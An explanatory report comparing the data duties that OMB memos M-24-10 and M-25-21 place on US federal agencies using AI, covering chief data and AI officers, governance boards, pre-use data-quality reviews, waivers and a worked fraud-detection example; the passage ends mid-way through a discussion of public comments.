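# Data duties of US federal agencies under the OMB AI memos M-24-10 and M-25-21

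## The two memos and the data laws behind them

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees how federal agencies run. Its director usually sets policy for all agencies through a memorandum, a numbered letter to the heads of departments and agencies. Agencies have to follow a memorandum's requirements even though it is not a statute or regulation. The word "must" marks a requirement, while "should" and "encouraged" mark recommendations that an agency may decline.

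Two OMB memos have governed how federal agencies use AI. Shalanda Young, OMB's director under President Biden, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) on March 28, 2024. Russell Vought, the director under President Trump, issued its successor, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), on April 3, 2025, which rescinded the first memo. Both cover AI in general, from staffing to contracts. They address data throughout because agencies need it to train, test and run AI systems, and their treatment of data relies on laws that Congress passed years earlier.

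### Whom the memos bind, and what they leave out

Both memos apply to the same agencies: executive departments, military departments, government corporations, the Executive Office of the President, and independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. They do not cover the Federal Election Commission, government-owned laboratories that contractors operate, or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Some duties, such as publishing an AI strategy, apply only to the 24 large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act (CFO Act agencies).

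Neither memo covers AI that is a component of a national security system, roughly a computer system used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The exclusion depends on the system rather than the department, so the memos still cover an ordinary personnel tool at the Department of Defense. Other policy governs the excluded systems. In June 2026, President Trump issued a separate directive for national security agencies. In it, he called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard advanced models and data centers from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

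Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum risk practices in both memos, including the main review of data quality, though OMB encourages them to follow these practices. Both memos also exclude basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop a particular AI application for agency use.

Both memos define "risks from the use of AI" as risks that arise when an agency relies on an AI output to make or inform a decision. In both, OMB states that this definition excludes some risks associated with AI, for example those to the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that goes into a model. Those risks remain mostly under older privacy and security policy.

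The memos also give the public nothing to enforce. In a footnote to each, OMB states that the memo governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. Someone who thinks an agency denied them a loan because of bad training data would have to rely on another law. The pressure to comply comes from inside government, through auditors and reports to OMB. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general said the agency needed an AI governance board and better classifications of its high-impact uses. GAO and Congress had already criticized the agency over AI. As a CFO Act agency, the SBA has been required to convene an AI governance board since 2024.

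### The statutes on AI

Both memos are based on two statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue such guidance. It also requires each agency to publish a compliance plan within 180 days of a memo or any update to it, and every two years after that until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed as part of a defense bill in 2022, requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI use cases. OMB also cites this act for its rules on AI contracts.

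M-24-10 had a third legal basis, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. Presidents can revoke executive orders, and this one lasted about fifteen months, but the statutes remained in force. That probably helps explain why the Trump administration rewrote the memo rather than simply withdrawing it, and why some duties, such as the compliance plans, reappear in M-25-21 in almost the same words.

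### The data law underneath

The data laws predate the memos. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, or Evidence Act, was meant to make agencies manage and use their data much as they do money or buildings. Its second title, the Open, Public, Electronic, and Necessary (OPEN) Government Data Act, requires each agency to keep a comprehensive data inventory, which lists its public and non-public data assets. A data asset is a collection of data elements or data sets that may be grouped together. It is an open government data asset if the agency releases it to the public in open form or could do so.

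The data that an agency uses to build or test an AI system can be a data asset, which is how a 2018 law applies to AI. The law is still in operation. OMB issued detailed guidance on it, M-25-05, in January 2025, and FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026) described agencies preparing for several requirements on their public inventories due at the end of September 2026.

Each agency must also have a Chief Data Officer (CDO), the official who manages its data. OMB's July 2019 memo M-19-23, which implemented the first part of the Evidence Act, established data governance bodies, the agency boards that set data policy. Agencies therefore already had a data official and a data board when OMB issued M-24-10, which cites the data governance body as an example of an existing board that could also serve as an agency's AI governance board.

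The OPEN Government Data Act also created a CDO Council, which was set to expire two years after the head of GAO reported on its work. According to OMB's *Re-establishing the Chief Data Officer Council* (2025), numbered M-25-06, the head of GAO submitted that report on December 15, 2022, so the council's legal basis lapsed on December 15, 2024. OMB re-established the council on January 15, 2025, with the same members and leadership structure. Its functions include setting government-wide best practices for data, encouraging agencies to share data with one another, and consulting the public on access to federal data. OMB also told it to coordinate with the council of Chief AI Officers, the officials who lead each agency's use of AI.

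Congress established the original council by statute, but the revived one rests on the OMB director's general authority over information resources, so a later director could end it with another memo. The CDO post and the inventory duty continued when the original council lapsed.

Neither AI memo replaces these data requirements. In both, OMB states that more general federal policies continue to apply and that officials keep their existing authorities. A data duty that appears in M-24-10 but not in M-25-21 may therefore still bind agencies through the OPEN Government Data Act or another OMB memo.

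### How one memo replaced the other

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. OMB published a draft of its AI memo two days later, took public comments, and issued the final M-24-10 in March 2024. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply the minimum risk practices or stop using the AI, but OMB could grant an extension of up to a year for a particular use.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 at the start of his second term in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that the repeal did not affect what agencies had already done under the order, so M-24-10 stayed in place for the time being. On January 23 the president signed Executive Order 14179, which started a review of the policies he had inherited. The White House (2025) announced M-25-21 as a revision that this order had directed.

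M-24-10 therefore lasted just over a year, and its risk practices were mandatory for only about four months of it. M-25-21 gave agencies a fresh 365 days to document their compliance, which took them to April 3, 2026. (Brookings puts the deadline at April 15, but it also dates the memo itself to April 15, 2025, twelve days late.)

M-25-21 still appears to be in force in December 2026. It has no expiry date, and no successor has surfaced. Later documents build on it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) uses its framework for the annual inventories. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds separate rules for buying language models, and those rules lapse after two years unless OMB extends them. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, was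 still advising other agencies on how to apply M-25-21 to hiring.

### What each memo argues

The rationale for M-24-10 starts with the risk that when an official acts on a flawed AI output, the resulting government decision may be unsafe, unfair or unlawful. OMB concluded that agencies may rely on AI only if they manage such risks, above all the risks to people's rights and safety. An agency should not use the AI if the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks. M-24-10 also covers AI adoption extensively, including in a section on removing "unnecessary and unhelpful barriers", but it makes adoption conditional on managing the risks.

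In M-25-21, OMB argues that excessive procedure delays the public's access to useful AI and wastes taxpayers' money. It directs agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risk. Safeguards remain, but they should be proportionate to the risk expected from the intended use. An agency must still stop using a high-impact system if it cannot properly mitigate the system's risk. The White House was blunter in its fact sheet on the new policies, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, where it criticized the previous administration's "risk-averse approach" and recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

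These positions are closer than the rhetoric suggests. Hardly anyone thinks agencies should ignore risk or adopt safeguards out of proportion to it. The two sides disagree about how much the safeguards burden agencies in practice, and neither memo offers evidence on that. OMB cites no case of harm in M-24-10 and no measure of delay in M-25-21. The practices were mandatory for only four months, which would not have produced much evidence anyway.

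### Which AI the safeguards cover

Under both memos the strictest duties, including the review of data before use, apply only to certain kinds of AI. M-24-10 had two categories:

- **Rights-impacting AI** is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities, or access to critical government services. A system that determines who is eligible for federal student aid is an example.
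- **Safety-impacting AI** is AI that either sets off an action directly or gives officials a principal basis for deciding something, where the result could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Software that controls the safety-critical functions of a dam would count.

M-25-21 combines these into one category, **high-impact AI**. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, access to services, health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. AI that decides applications for federal loans is an example.

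The merged definition no longer includes effects on the climate and environment. Each memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be covered, and FedScoop noted that the second list no longer includes election integrity or the copying of a person's voice or likeness without consent. An agency could still find such a use to be high-impact, because the list is not exhaustive.

M-25-21 also narrowed the presumption, a less visible change that may matter more. The presumption in M-24-10 applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, while the one in M-25-21 applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision. Suppose a caseworker reads an AI summary of an application and is swayed by it. Under M-24-10, the agency had to presume that the tool was covered, and only its Chief AI Officer could decide otherwise, after a documented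 risk assessment. Under M-25-21, the agency can ask at the outset whether the summary was a principal basis for the decision.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that OPM does not consider AI for evaluating job applicants high-impact in most instances. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the supporting data, weighs the logic and adopts the result has supplied the justification for the decision. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said that agencies had too often assumed that any AI in hiring met the high-impact standard, which lends some support to the complaint about excess caution. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still be exempt from every safeguard. OPM's reading depends heavily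 on busy hiring officials doing the independent review it describes, and it gives agencies a reason to assume that they do.

### Continuity or a change of direction

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reads M-25-21 as largely a continuation of M-24-10, saying that OMB reinforced the earlier framework when it could have dismantled it. Brookings notes that M-25-21 kept the Chief AI Officers, whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024, along with the governance boards, the use case inventories, and the testing and impact assessments for sensitive uses. Brookings understates the continuity on one point. It presents the public disclosure of waivers, which agencies use to excuse a system from a safeguard, as new in 2025, but M-24-10 already required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver.

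The White House fact sheet gives the opposite account, that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, took a middle position. It described the new policies as similar in their elements to the earlier ones, but with a more flexible model that leaves more to each agency.

All three could be describing the same document. Brookings mostly counts offices and procedures, and those did mostly survive. But OMB can keep an office and remove its duties, or keep a form and require less information on it, and this kind of count would miss both changes. Brookings also says little about data except that both memos favor sharing it. If its reading holds for data too, the same officials should still govern data for AI, agencies should still have to check it for the same defects before use, and inventorying and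 releasing it should still be mandatory.

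## Who governs data for AI, and what agency AI strategies must say

The Brookings reading is mostly right about who governs data, partly because M-24-10 gave data officials so small a role that M-25-21 had little to remove. OMB names the Chief Data Officer (CDO) twice in the governance section of M-24-10 and twice in the whole of M-25-21. None of these passages contains a "must" addressed to the CDO. Both memos put the Chief AI Officer (CAIO) in charge and mention the CDO only as a candidate for that job or as someone the CAIO works with.

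### The Chief Data Officer's small part

Under either memo, an agency head may give the CAIO job to the CDO or another existing official, such as the Chief Information Officer (CIO), who runs the agency's IT. The person must have significant expertise in AI. At CFO Act agencies, M-24-10 also required that a primary role of the CAIO be the agency's use of AI "specifically, as opposed to data or IT issues in general". A CDO could still qualify, because AI had to be a primary role but not the only one. However, a CFO Act agency would have struggled to meet this requirement if it added the CAIO title to its CDO's existing workload.

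M-25-21 has no such condition. OMB also lowered the minimum civil service grade for CAIOs at smaller agencies from GS-15 to GS-14, so more data officials qualify. Both changes make it easier for one person to hold the two posts.

M-25-21 slightly reduces the CDO's role as the CAIO's partner. Under M-24-10, the CAIO had to work with the CIO, the CDO and others to ensure the agency inventoried, shared and released the data it used to develop and test AI. M-25-21 keeps this duty, but the CAIO now coordinates with the agency's "relevant officials". An agency can hardly leave out the official who manages its data by law, so the change may make little difference unless the CAIO and CDO don't get along. In that case, the CDO can no longer cite explicit wording in the memo. M-24-10 also listed data governance officials among the partners with whom the CAIO had to set up controls against non-compliant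 AI, and M-25-21 does not.

Although M-25-21 removes the CDO's named role from a requirement, it encourages CAIOs and CDOs to coordinate on standard data formats and on interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and use data. M-24-10 gave similar advice, but to agencies in general.

Neither memo specifies where the CAIO's job ends and the CDO's begins. The CAIO must ensure that the agency inventories its AI data, but the CDO may already be responsible for the agency's entire data inventory. *2025 CDO Council Survey Results* (Adams and Hall) uses the Department of Agriculture's CDO, who is responsible for the department's data inventory policy, as its example of an official with ultimate accountability. If a training data set is missing from such an inventory, either official could be at fault. OMB's assurance that officials keep their existing authorities does not resolve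 this overlap.

### AI governance boards

The boards changed more than the officials did, though data kept its seat.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 60 days (May 27, 2024) | 90 days (July 2, 2025) |
| Chair and vice-chair | Deputy secretary or equivalent, with the CAIO as vice-chair | The same |
| Seats always required | IT, cybersecurity, data, statistics, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, equity, budget, legal, human capital, procurement, agency management, customer experience, program evaluation, program offices that use AI | IT, cybersecurity, data, statistics, privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, budget, legal |
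| Seats required "when relevant" | None | Human capital, procurement, agency management, customer experience, program evaluation, program offices that use AI |
| Meetings | At least twice a year | No minimum |
| Use of an existing board | Allowed if it meets the rules on chairs and seats, with data governance bodies as an example | Allowed, with no example |

Neither memo reserves the board's data seat for the CDO. M-24-10 required "senior agency officials" responsible for each subject, but M-25-21 requires only "appropriate representation" from the offices concerned, so a CDO could send a junior analyst and the agency would still comply. M-25-21 also drops the minimum number of meetings, which could matter more. OMB still expects the board to "coordinate and govern", so an agency would struggle to defend a board that never met, but auditors no longer have a required number of meetings to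 check against.

An agency can still use its data governance body as its AI board. M-25-21 no longer gives this as an example, but it directs agencies to use existing tools and processes for AI governance whenever possible, to avoid creating more bureaucracy. A single board would presumably consider a proposed AI system and its data together. But the deputy secretary must chair the board and has little time, so routine data questions could get less attention than before.

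In M-25-21, OMB set up an interagency Chief AI Officer Council. Its required members are the CAIOs of the CFO Act agencies and representatives of the White House science office and the Director of National Intelligence. Data officers, who have their own council, have no required seat.

### What the strategies have to cover

Under both memos, every agency that uses or expects to use AI must write a compliance plan explaining how it will follow the memo. CFO Act agencies must also publish an AI strategy, which describes where they want to use AI and the obstacles they face. Data is covered mainly in the strategy, where M-25-21 requires more than M-24-10 did.

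M-24-10 gave agencies 365 days to produce an AI strategy. The required contents included data as one item in a list of infrastructure, alongside computing, testing and cybersecurity compliance. A separate section gave fuller but optional advice. It recommended that agencies build the capacity to share, curate and govern data for AI, including data that third parties manage for them, and explore using publicly available information. It also recommended that they assess any data used to develop, test or maintain AI for quality, representativeness and bias, whatever its source. Representativeness is how well data reflects the people or cases on which the agency will use the AI.

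In M-25-21, OMB gave agencies 180 days to produce a strategy and made data a separate required subject. The strategy must include plans or processes to "ensure access to quality data for AI and data traceability". A footnote describes traceability as the agency's ability to track and internally audit the data sets it uses for AI and, where relevant, key metadata (such as the data's source or date). It adds that clear documentation that individual users can understand helps significantly. M-24-10 did not require strategies to cover any of this.

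OMB is less clear about what it means by "quality data". The footnote to that phrase repeats the M-24-10 advice on sharing, curating and governing data almost word for word, but omits the sentence on assessing data for quality, representativeness and bias. Agencies therefore have plenty of guidance on access to data but almost none on how to judge its quality, even though they must plan for access to quality data. High-impact systems have their own data review before use, but the strategy covers all of an agency's AI.

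Representativeness does reappear in another new duty. M-25-21 gave every agency 270 days, until December 29, 2025, to revisit its internal policies on data, IT infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, and to update them where necessary. OMB's examples of what the data policies might cover are the data inventory, making quality data available for AI, lawful access to agency, third-party and public data, and representativeness, but not bias. M-24-10 did not require an equivalent review, only that agencies plan updates to their AI principles.

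The review is a fairly weak duty because an agency decides for itself whether an update is necessary, and M-25-21 does not require it to publish the result. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell a thorough revision from a cursory one.

### What agencies have published

The strategy requirement in M-24-10 had little time to have an effect, because strategies were due on March 28, 2025, six days before M-25-21 replaced the memo. An agency that missed the deadline almost immediately had a new one, for a strategy with different required contents.

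Agencies' compliance plans and AI strategies under M-25-21 were due by September 30, 2025. After the deadline, FedScoop found roughly 20 compliance plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies, but it could find neither document for nine of the CFO Act agencies. Some of the missing documents may have appeared later. For example, FedScoop found only a strategy from the Department of Agriculture, whose compliance plan is dated October 2025. Still, a large share of the biggest agencies seem to have missed the deadline, which federal law set for the plans and OMB set for the strategies.

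The published plans show several arrangements for governing data and AI. USDA (2025) names Christopher Alvares, its "Chief Data and AI Officer", as the plan's author, so the official who governs the department's data also leads its use of AI. The Department of the Treasury's plan (2025) comes from its CAIO, Paras Malik. The department uses its AI Governance Board to expand access to funding, which gives the board more influence than a purely advisory one would have. It addresses data barriers more vaguely, by committing to improved governance, investment and training. CAIOs also prepared the Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) and the National Archives and Records Administration's *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). NARA is a smaller agency that M-25-21 does not require to have a board or a strategy.

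According to a summary of agency strategies in the National Law Review, the Department of Energy has separate chief data and chief AI officers, as well as data and AI governance boards, which lead its data work and enforce its data policies. The same summary reports that agencies are building catalogs that prioritize data standards and traceability for AI. This is some evidence that the traceability requirement has had an effect, although the data laws already pushed agencies to catalog their data.

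### What the two surveys can show

Two surveys from 2025 gathered CDOs' own views. The CDO Council surveyed its members, and Adams and Hall, two data scientists at the Department of Agriculture, analyzed the 30 responses, down from 42 the year before. The responses came from 29 agencies, only nine of them large, and the government has about 100 CDOs. Of the CDOs, 22% held the post on an interim basis, though 80% had been in it for more than a year. The CDO Council reports that respondents consistently called high-quality, well-governed data the essential foundation for responsible AI, as one would expect of data officers. More usefully, one respondent asked the council to share examples of successful monitoring for bias and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change).

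The other survey comes from the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes open data and evidence-based policy, working with the consulting firm Deloitte. The Data Foundation's *New Federal CDO Survey Reveals How Data Leaders are Navigating a Year* (2026) gives these results:

- 30% of CDOs also served as CAIO.
- 64% were "very" or "completely" involved in setting data governance policies for AI.
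- 96% worked with AI leaders at least monthly, and 70% weekly.

Nextgov/FCW's *Agency data leads worry about staff capacity to tackle statutory requirements* (2026) adds that about 40% had lost six or more employees in the past year, and many leadership posts on data teams were vacant or held by acting officials.

The Data Foundation invited 189 people to respond, a number that Nextgov/FCW gives as the number of respondents. The response rate was 12%, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*, so about 23 people responded. The published percentages fit that number well. With 23 respondents, the 30% who also served as CAIO were seven people, and the 40% who lost six or more employees were about nine.

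With so few respondents, an error of one or two people can noticeably change a reported result. The Data Foundation reports that 48% of CDOs have five or fewer full-time staff, while Darris (2026), in *Navigating Transition and Change*, and Deloitte's *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey* both report 57% from the same survey. The difference is probably two people. The CDO Council's results have the same problem. Adams and Hall describe as notable an increase from 2.4% to 16.1% in the share of CDOs who manage open data day to day, but that is an increase from one person to five. The number of respondents who are partners in data modernization is 15 in one version of their slides and 14 in the other.

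The respondents may also be unrepresentative. Where a post was vacant, there was nobody to respond, and officers who had just lost most of their team may not have bothered, so the staff losses could be worse than reported. The Data Foundation also invited statistical officials and the CDOs of bureaus within departments. Few of them would be in line for their department's CAIO post, so the 30% could understate how often one person holds both an agency's top data job and its CAIO post. The survey measures success by self-assessment. Darris reports that 61% of CDOs rated themselves very or completely successful in their mission, up from 43% the year before, in a year when many lost staff. They may have achieved more with fewer people, or set themselves lower goals.

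The surveys show that some CDOs run AI as well as data, some lost a good part of their staff, and some doubt they can meet their legal duties. They can't be used to estimate how common any of this is, and changes from year to year mean little when different people answer each time.

According to Darris, 39% of CDOs reported no collaboration with their agency's statistical or evaluation officials. Both memos require data and statistics to be represented on the AI governance board, which should bring those officials together. Some of these CDOs must work at small agencies without a board, or in bureaus below the level where one sits, but it would be useful to know how many work at the same level as a board.

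### One official or two

Chief data officers (CDOs) were often leading AI work before OMB required agencies to have chief AI officers (CAIOs). Government Executive's *AI is a rising priority for federal chief data officers* (2023) reported on a CDO Council survey from late 2023, when agencies were only starting to name CAIOs. Of 35 CDOs, 40% were their agency's primary accountable official for AI, and another 45% were partners on AI. M-24-10's condition that a large agency's CAIO focus on AI therefore went against existing practice at many agencies.

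The main argument for combining the posts is that AI decisions depend on data, so the person who makes them should understand the data. Nick Hart, the Data Foundation's president, told GovCIO Media & Research that having one official removes a coordination problem that can slow decisions, and that this person is more likely to know the data quality and governance requirements that determine whether AI works. Taka Ariga, who was both CAIO and CDO at the Office of Personnel Management, cited faster alignment and clearer accountability. Ariga also said that smaller agencies often lack the budget or legal authority for another senior executive.

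The argument against combining the two posts is partly about time. In Ariga's words, "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". A CDO has legal duties unrelated to AI, such as opening data to the public, that are easy to postpone when the White House is pressing for AI adoption. Hart thinks this is already happening. In the Data Foundation's survey, the share of CDOs who worked with the private sector at least monthly fell from 72% to 57%, and with the general public from 40% to 28%. Hart blames the consolidation of roles, but the survey can't support that. Only about seven respondents held both posts, and many respondents had lost staff, which would explain the decline just as well.

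Giving one person both posts also creates a conflict of interest, which may be the better argument for two officials. In M-25-21, OMB describes the CAIO as someone who will "champion their agency's AI goals", while a good CDO sometimes has to say that the data is not fit for a project. Two officials would bring that disagreement to the deputy secretary or the board, but one person holding both posts may never raise it with anyone else. Combining posts also means fewer people on the board. At the State Department, according to GovCIO Media & Research, Amy Ritualo is both acting chief data and AI officer and the statistical official, so one person leads three of the functions that OMB wants represented there.

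The case for one official seems stronger at a small agency, where the realistic alternative is a CAIO with no staff and little knowledge of the agency's data. At a large agency, the time and conflict problems are more serious, and the agency can afford two people.

Large agencies, however, mostly seem to be choosing differently. Of the cabinet departments that GovCIO Media & Research lists with officials who hold several posts, Agriculture and State combine AI with data. Four others (Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor) combine AI with IT by having the CIO serve as CAIO. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that when the CDO doesn't get the AI job, the CIO usually does. In those four departments, one official controls both the AI program and the systems it runs on, and M-25-21 no longer names the CDO as someone that official must work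 with on AI data.

That official can also have wide discretion. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, October 2026) reported that the department's CAIO may now waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on particular uses, and that this alarmed outside experts. OMB's own conditions for waivers still apply to high-impact AI, but the CAIO can waive any data safeguard that the department itself adds in the directive.

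Deloitte and the Data Foundation recommend that agency leaders write guidance that sets out the separate duties of CDOs, CIOs and CAIOs. According to Darris, 87% of CDOs find their responsibilities at least somewhat clear, but 39% want OMB to say more about their responsibilities and authorities, and 48% want direction from their own leadership.

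## Checking data quality before AI is used

Under both memos, agencies must judge whether the data is good enough for a particular AI system as part of an AI impact assessment. They must complete this assessment before using rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI (under M-24-10) or high-impact AI (under M-25-21). M-24-10 listed five things that agencies had to document about the data, while M-25-21 calls for a summary that covers only some of them.

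The requirement to check data quality comes from Executive Order 14110, in which President Biden told OMB to have agencies assess data quality and look for discriminatory effects, where appropriate (quoted in Friedler and Selbst, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, 2025). By 2025 the order no longer bound OMB, but OMB kept a shorter version of the data check.

### Five items and a fallback

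In M-24-10, OMB told agencies to assess the quality of the data used to design, develop, train, test and operate the AI, and its fitness for the AI's purpose. They had to document at least:

- the process of collecting and preparing the data, including the provenance of anything used to train, fine-tune or operate the AI (where it came from and how it reached its present form)
- the quality of the data, and its representativeness for the intended purpose
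- how the data is relevant to the task, and why it should be useful for developing, testing and operating the AI
- whether the data is broad enough for the range of inputs the AI might meet in the real world, and how the agency or vendor has dealt with gaps
- for data that the federal government maintains, whether the agency could release it as an open government data asset

OMB set no minimum standard for data quality. An agency could record that its data had gaps and still meet the data requirement. Those gaps had consequences later, when an independent evaluator had to confirm that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks.

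Vendors rarely hand over their training data, so M-24-10 required an agency that could not get the data after a reasonable effort to obtain "sufficient descriptive information" from the vendor to cover the same items. OMB did not say how much description was sufficient.

For rights-impacting AI, an agency also had to document any use of data about a class protected by federal nondiscrimination law, such as race or age. It had to test whether the AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that reduced equity. If it could not adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions. OMB also recommended checking for proxies, which are attributes that let a model infer a protected characteristic missing from the data. For example, a model can infer race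 from ZIP codes.

### What M-25-21 kept

Under M-25-21, the AI impact assessment must address "the quality and appropriateness of the relevant data and model capability". The agency must summarize the data used at each stage, from design to operation, and the data's fitness for the AI's purpose. It must also describe how it collected and prepared the data, state whether it will release the data as an open government data asset and, when applicable, describe any information about protected classes.

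M-24-10 required agencies to document data provenance and recommended that they get information about it from vendors. M-25-21 contains only a recommendation, which "encourages" agencies, where practicable, to document the provenance of the data behind AI that they buy. This leaves out AI that they build themselves. M-25-21 mentions representativeness only as an example of what agencies might cover when they revisit their internal data policies. It no longer mentions relevance, breadth or gaps in the data, though a careful account of fitness for purpose would have to cover all three.

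M-25-21 also drops the fallback for vendor data. This makes it stricter on paper, because an agency must summarize a vendor's training data even if the vendor refuses to describe it. In practice, agencies will probably summarize whatever information vendors give them. The wording on open data also changed slightly, so an agency now states whether it will release the data rather than whether it could.

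M-25-21 drops M-24-10's duties to test for disparities and its advice on proxies. Agencies must still document potential impacts on civil rights and any plans to mitigate harms such as unlawful discrimination. Once the AI is in use, they must monitor it, where feasible, for effects that may violate civil rights law.

Friedler and Selbst find many of the cuts in M-25-21 hard to interpret. The memo is about 9,700 words, down from 14,700 in M-24-10, and OMB may have removed some detail because agencies no longer needed the explanation. That could explain why OMB dropped relevance and breadth, but it does not explain well why OMB moved provenance and representativeness to parts of the memo where they carry less force.

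Friedler and Selbst think OMB probably meant to weaken the protections against discrimination, because the words "equity" and "bias" have disappeared and the remaining concern is with discrimination that is already illegal. In Executive Order 14281, President Trump rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent. The harm from flawed training data is mostly unintended, so an agency that follows the president's view could find a large disparity and conclude that it has nothing unlawful to mitigate. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 and is not a neutral observer, but the wording supports this reading.

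### Reviewers, signatures, waivers and pilots

Both memos require a review by someone who did not develop the system, but the reviewer has less power under M-25-21. Under M-24-10, the chief AI officer, an oversight board or an existing testing office did the review and had to ensure that the system was fit to use. M-25-21 allows anyone suitable within the agency to do it, and the reviewer identifies "potential concerns or gaps". These comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must then sign the assessment.

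The signature is new, and it helps auditors by showing them who decided that the data was good enough. However, M-25-21 moves risk acceptance down to the lowest appropriate level, so the person who signs may find it hard to stop a project that senior leaders want.

Under M-24-10, an agency that could not meet the December 1, 2024 deadline had to request an extension before October 15, and the extension could not be renewed. M-25-21 does not provide for extensions to its 365-day deadline.

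An agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) can waive any of the practices, including the data check, for a particular system. The test is the same in both memos, although Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, describes the M-25-21 standard as more permissive. After a risk assessment of the system in context, the CAIO must find in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The CAIO cannot delegate this decision, must recertify each waiver annually and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

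The exemption for pilot programs loosens the requirements more. M-24-10 encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, with strong safeguards. M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is "of limited scale and duration", the CAIO certifies and tracks it, and people can opt in and out when possible. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB does not say how large or long a limited pilot can be. An agency could therefore test a system on real applicants before anyone has finished checking the data.

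### A fraud model under both memos

Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that a vendor trained on private insurance claims. The agency fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 200,000 of its own past claims, each showing whether an investigator found fraud. The agency then holds payment on new claims that the model flags.

Both memos list the detection of fraud against government services among the uses they presume to be covered. Under M-25-21, the agency could argue that a flag which only prompts an investigator to take a look is not a principal basis for any decision. That would be hard to maintain when the flag itself stops the payment. If the system is covered, the agency's file must contain the following:

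| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's insurance data | Collection, preparation and provenance, or a sufficient description from the vendor | Summary, including collection and preparation |
| Agency's past claims | Collection, preparation and provenance | Summary, including collection and preparation |
| Quality | Quality of both data sets for detecting benefit fraud | Quality and appropriateness of both data sets and of the model's capability |
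| Representativeness | Whether the past claims resemble those the model will screen | Not named |
| Relevance | Why private insurance claims help to detect benefit fraud | Only as part of fitness for purpose |
| Breadth and gaps | Whether the data covers rare kinds of claim, and what anyone did about gaps | Not named |
| Open data | Whether the agency could release its records | Whether it will release them |
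| Protected classes | Any use of data on age, race and so on | A description of that information, when applicable |
| Proxies | Recommended check, for example on ZIP codes | Not named |
| Disparities | Test of performance across demographic groups, and any mitigation | Potential impacts on civil rights, and any planned mitigation |
| Approval | Independent evaluation | Independent reviewer's comments and a signature accepting the risk |

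The most likely flaw in this data is that investigators chose which claims to investigate. If they concentrated on certain neighborhoods for years, the records will show more fraud there. Dishonest claims that nobody investigated will count as honest. Answering the M-24-10 questions about provenance and representativeness would lead an agency fairly directly to this problem.

An investigator's finding is an imperfect measure of actual fraud. Under M-25-21, a careful analyst would raise this when assessing whether the data is fit for purpose, but a hurried one could write only that the data consists of 200,000 past claims from the agency's case system, with duplicates removed, and that it suits the task. M-25-21 calls for assessments to use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes", and a good reviewer could cite that phrase to ask for more information.

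M-24-10 also required the agency to notify people when its AI classified a transaction as fraudulent. M-25-21 does not require this notice, though it still requires access to human review and an appeal when appropriate. Claimants who do not know that a model flagged them are less likely to point out a mistake in their records.

### Should agencies check the data or the results?

OMB settled on the M-24-10 wording after an argument over whether agencies should check an AI system's inputs or its outputs. It received 208 submissions on its draft, *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023), and answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which does not identify who made which comment.

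One group, which presumably included vendors, wanted the checks to focus on outputs. They said that fully documenting training data was infeasible for AI trained on hundreds of gigabytes and could force vendors to reveal trade secrets. They proposed that agencies either accept summary information showing that the system was robust and the data fit for purpose, or check only the data that the agencies contributed themselves, for example in fine-tuning.

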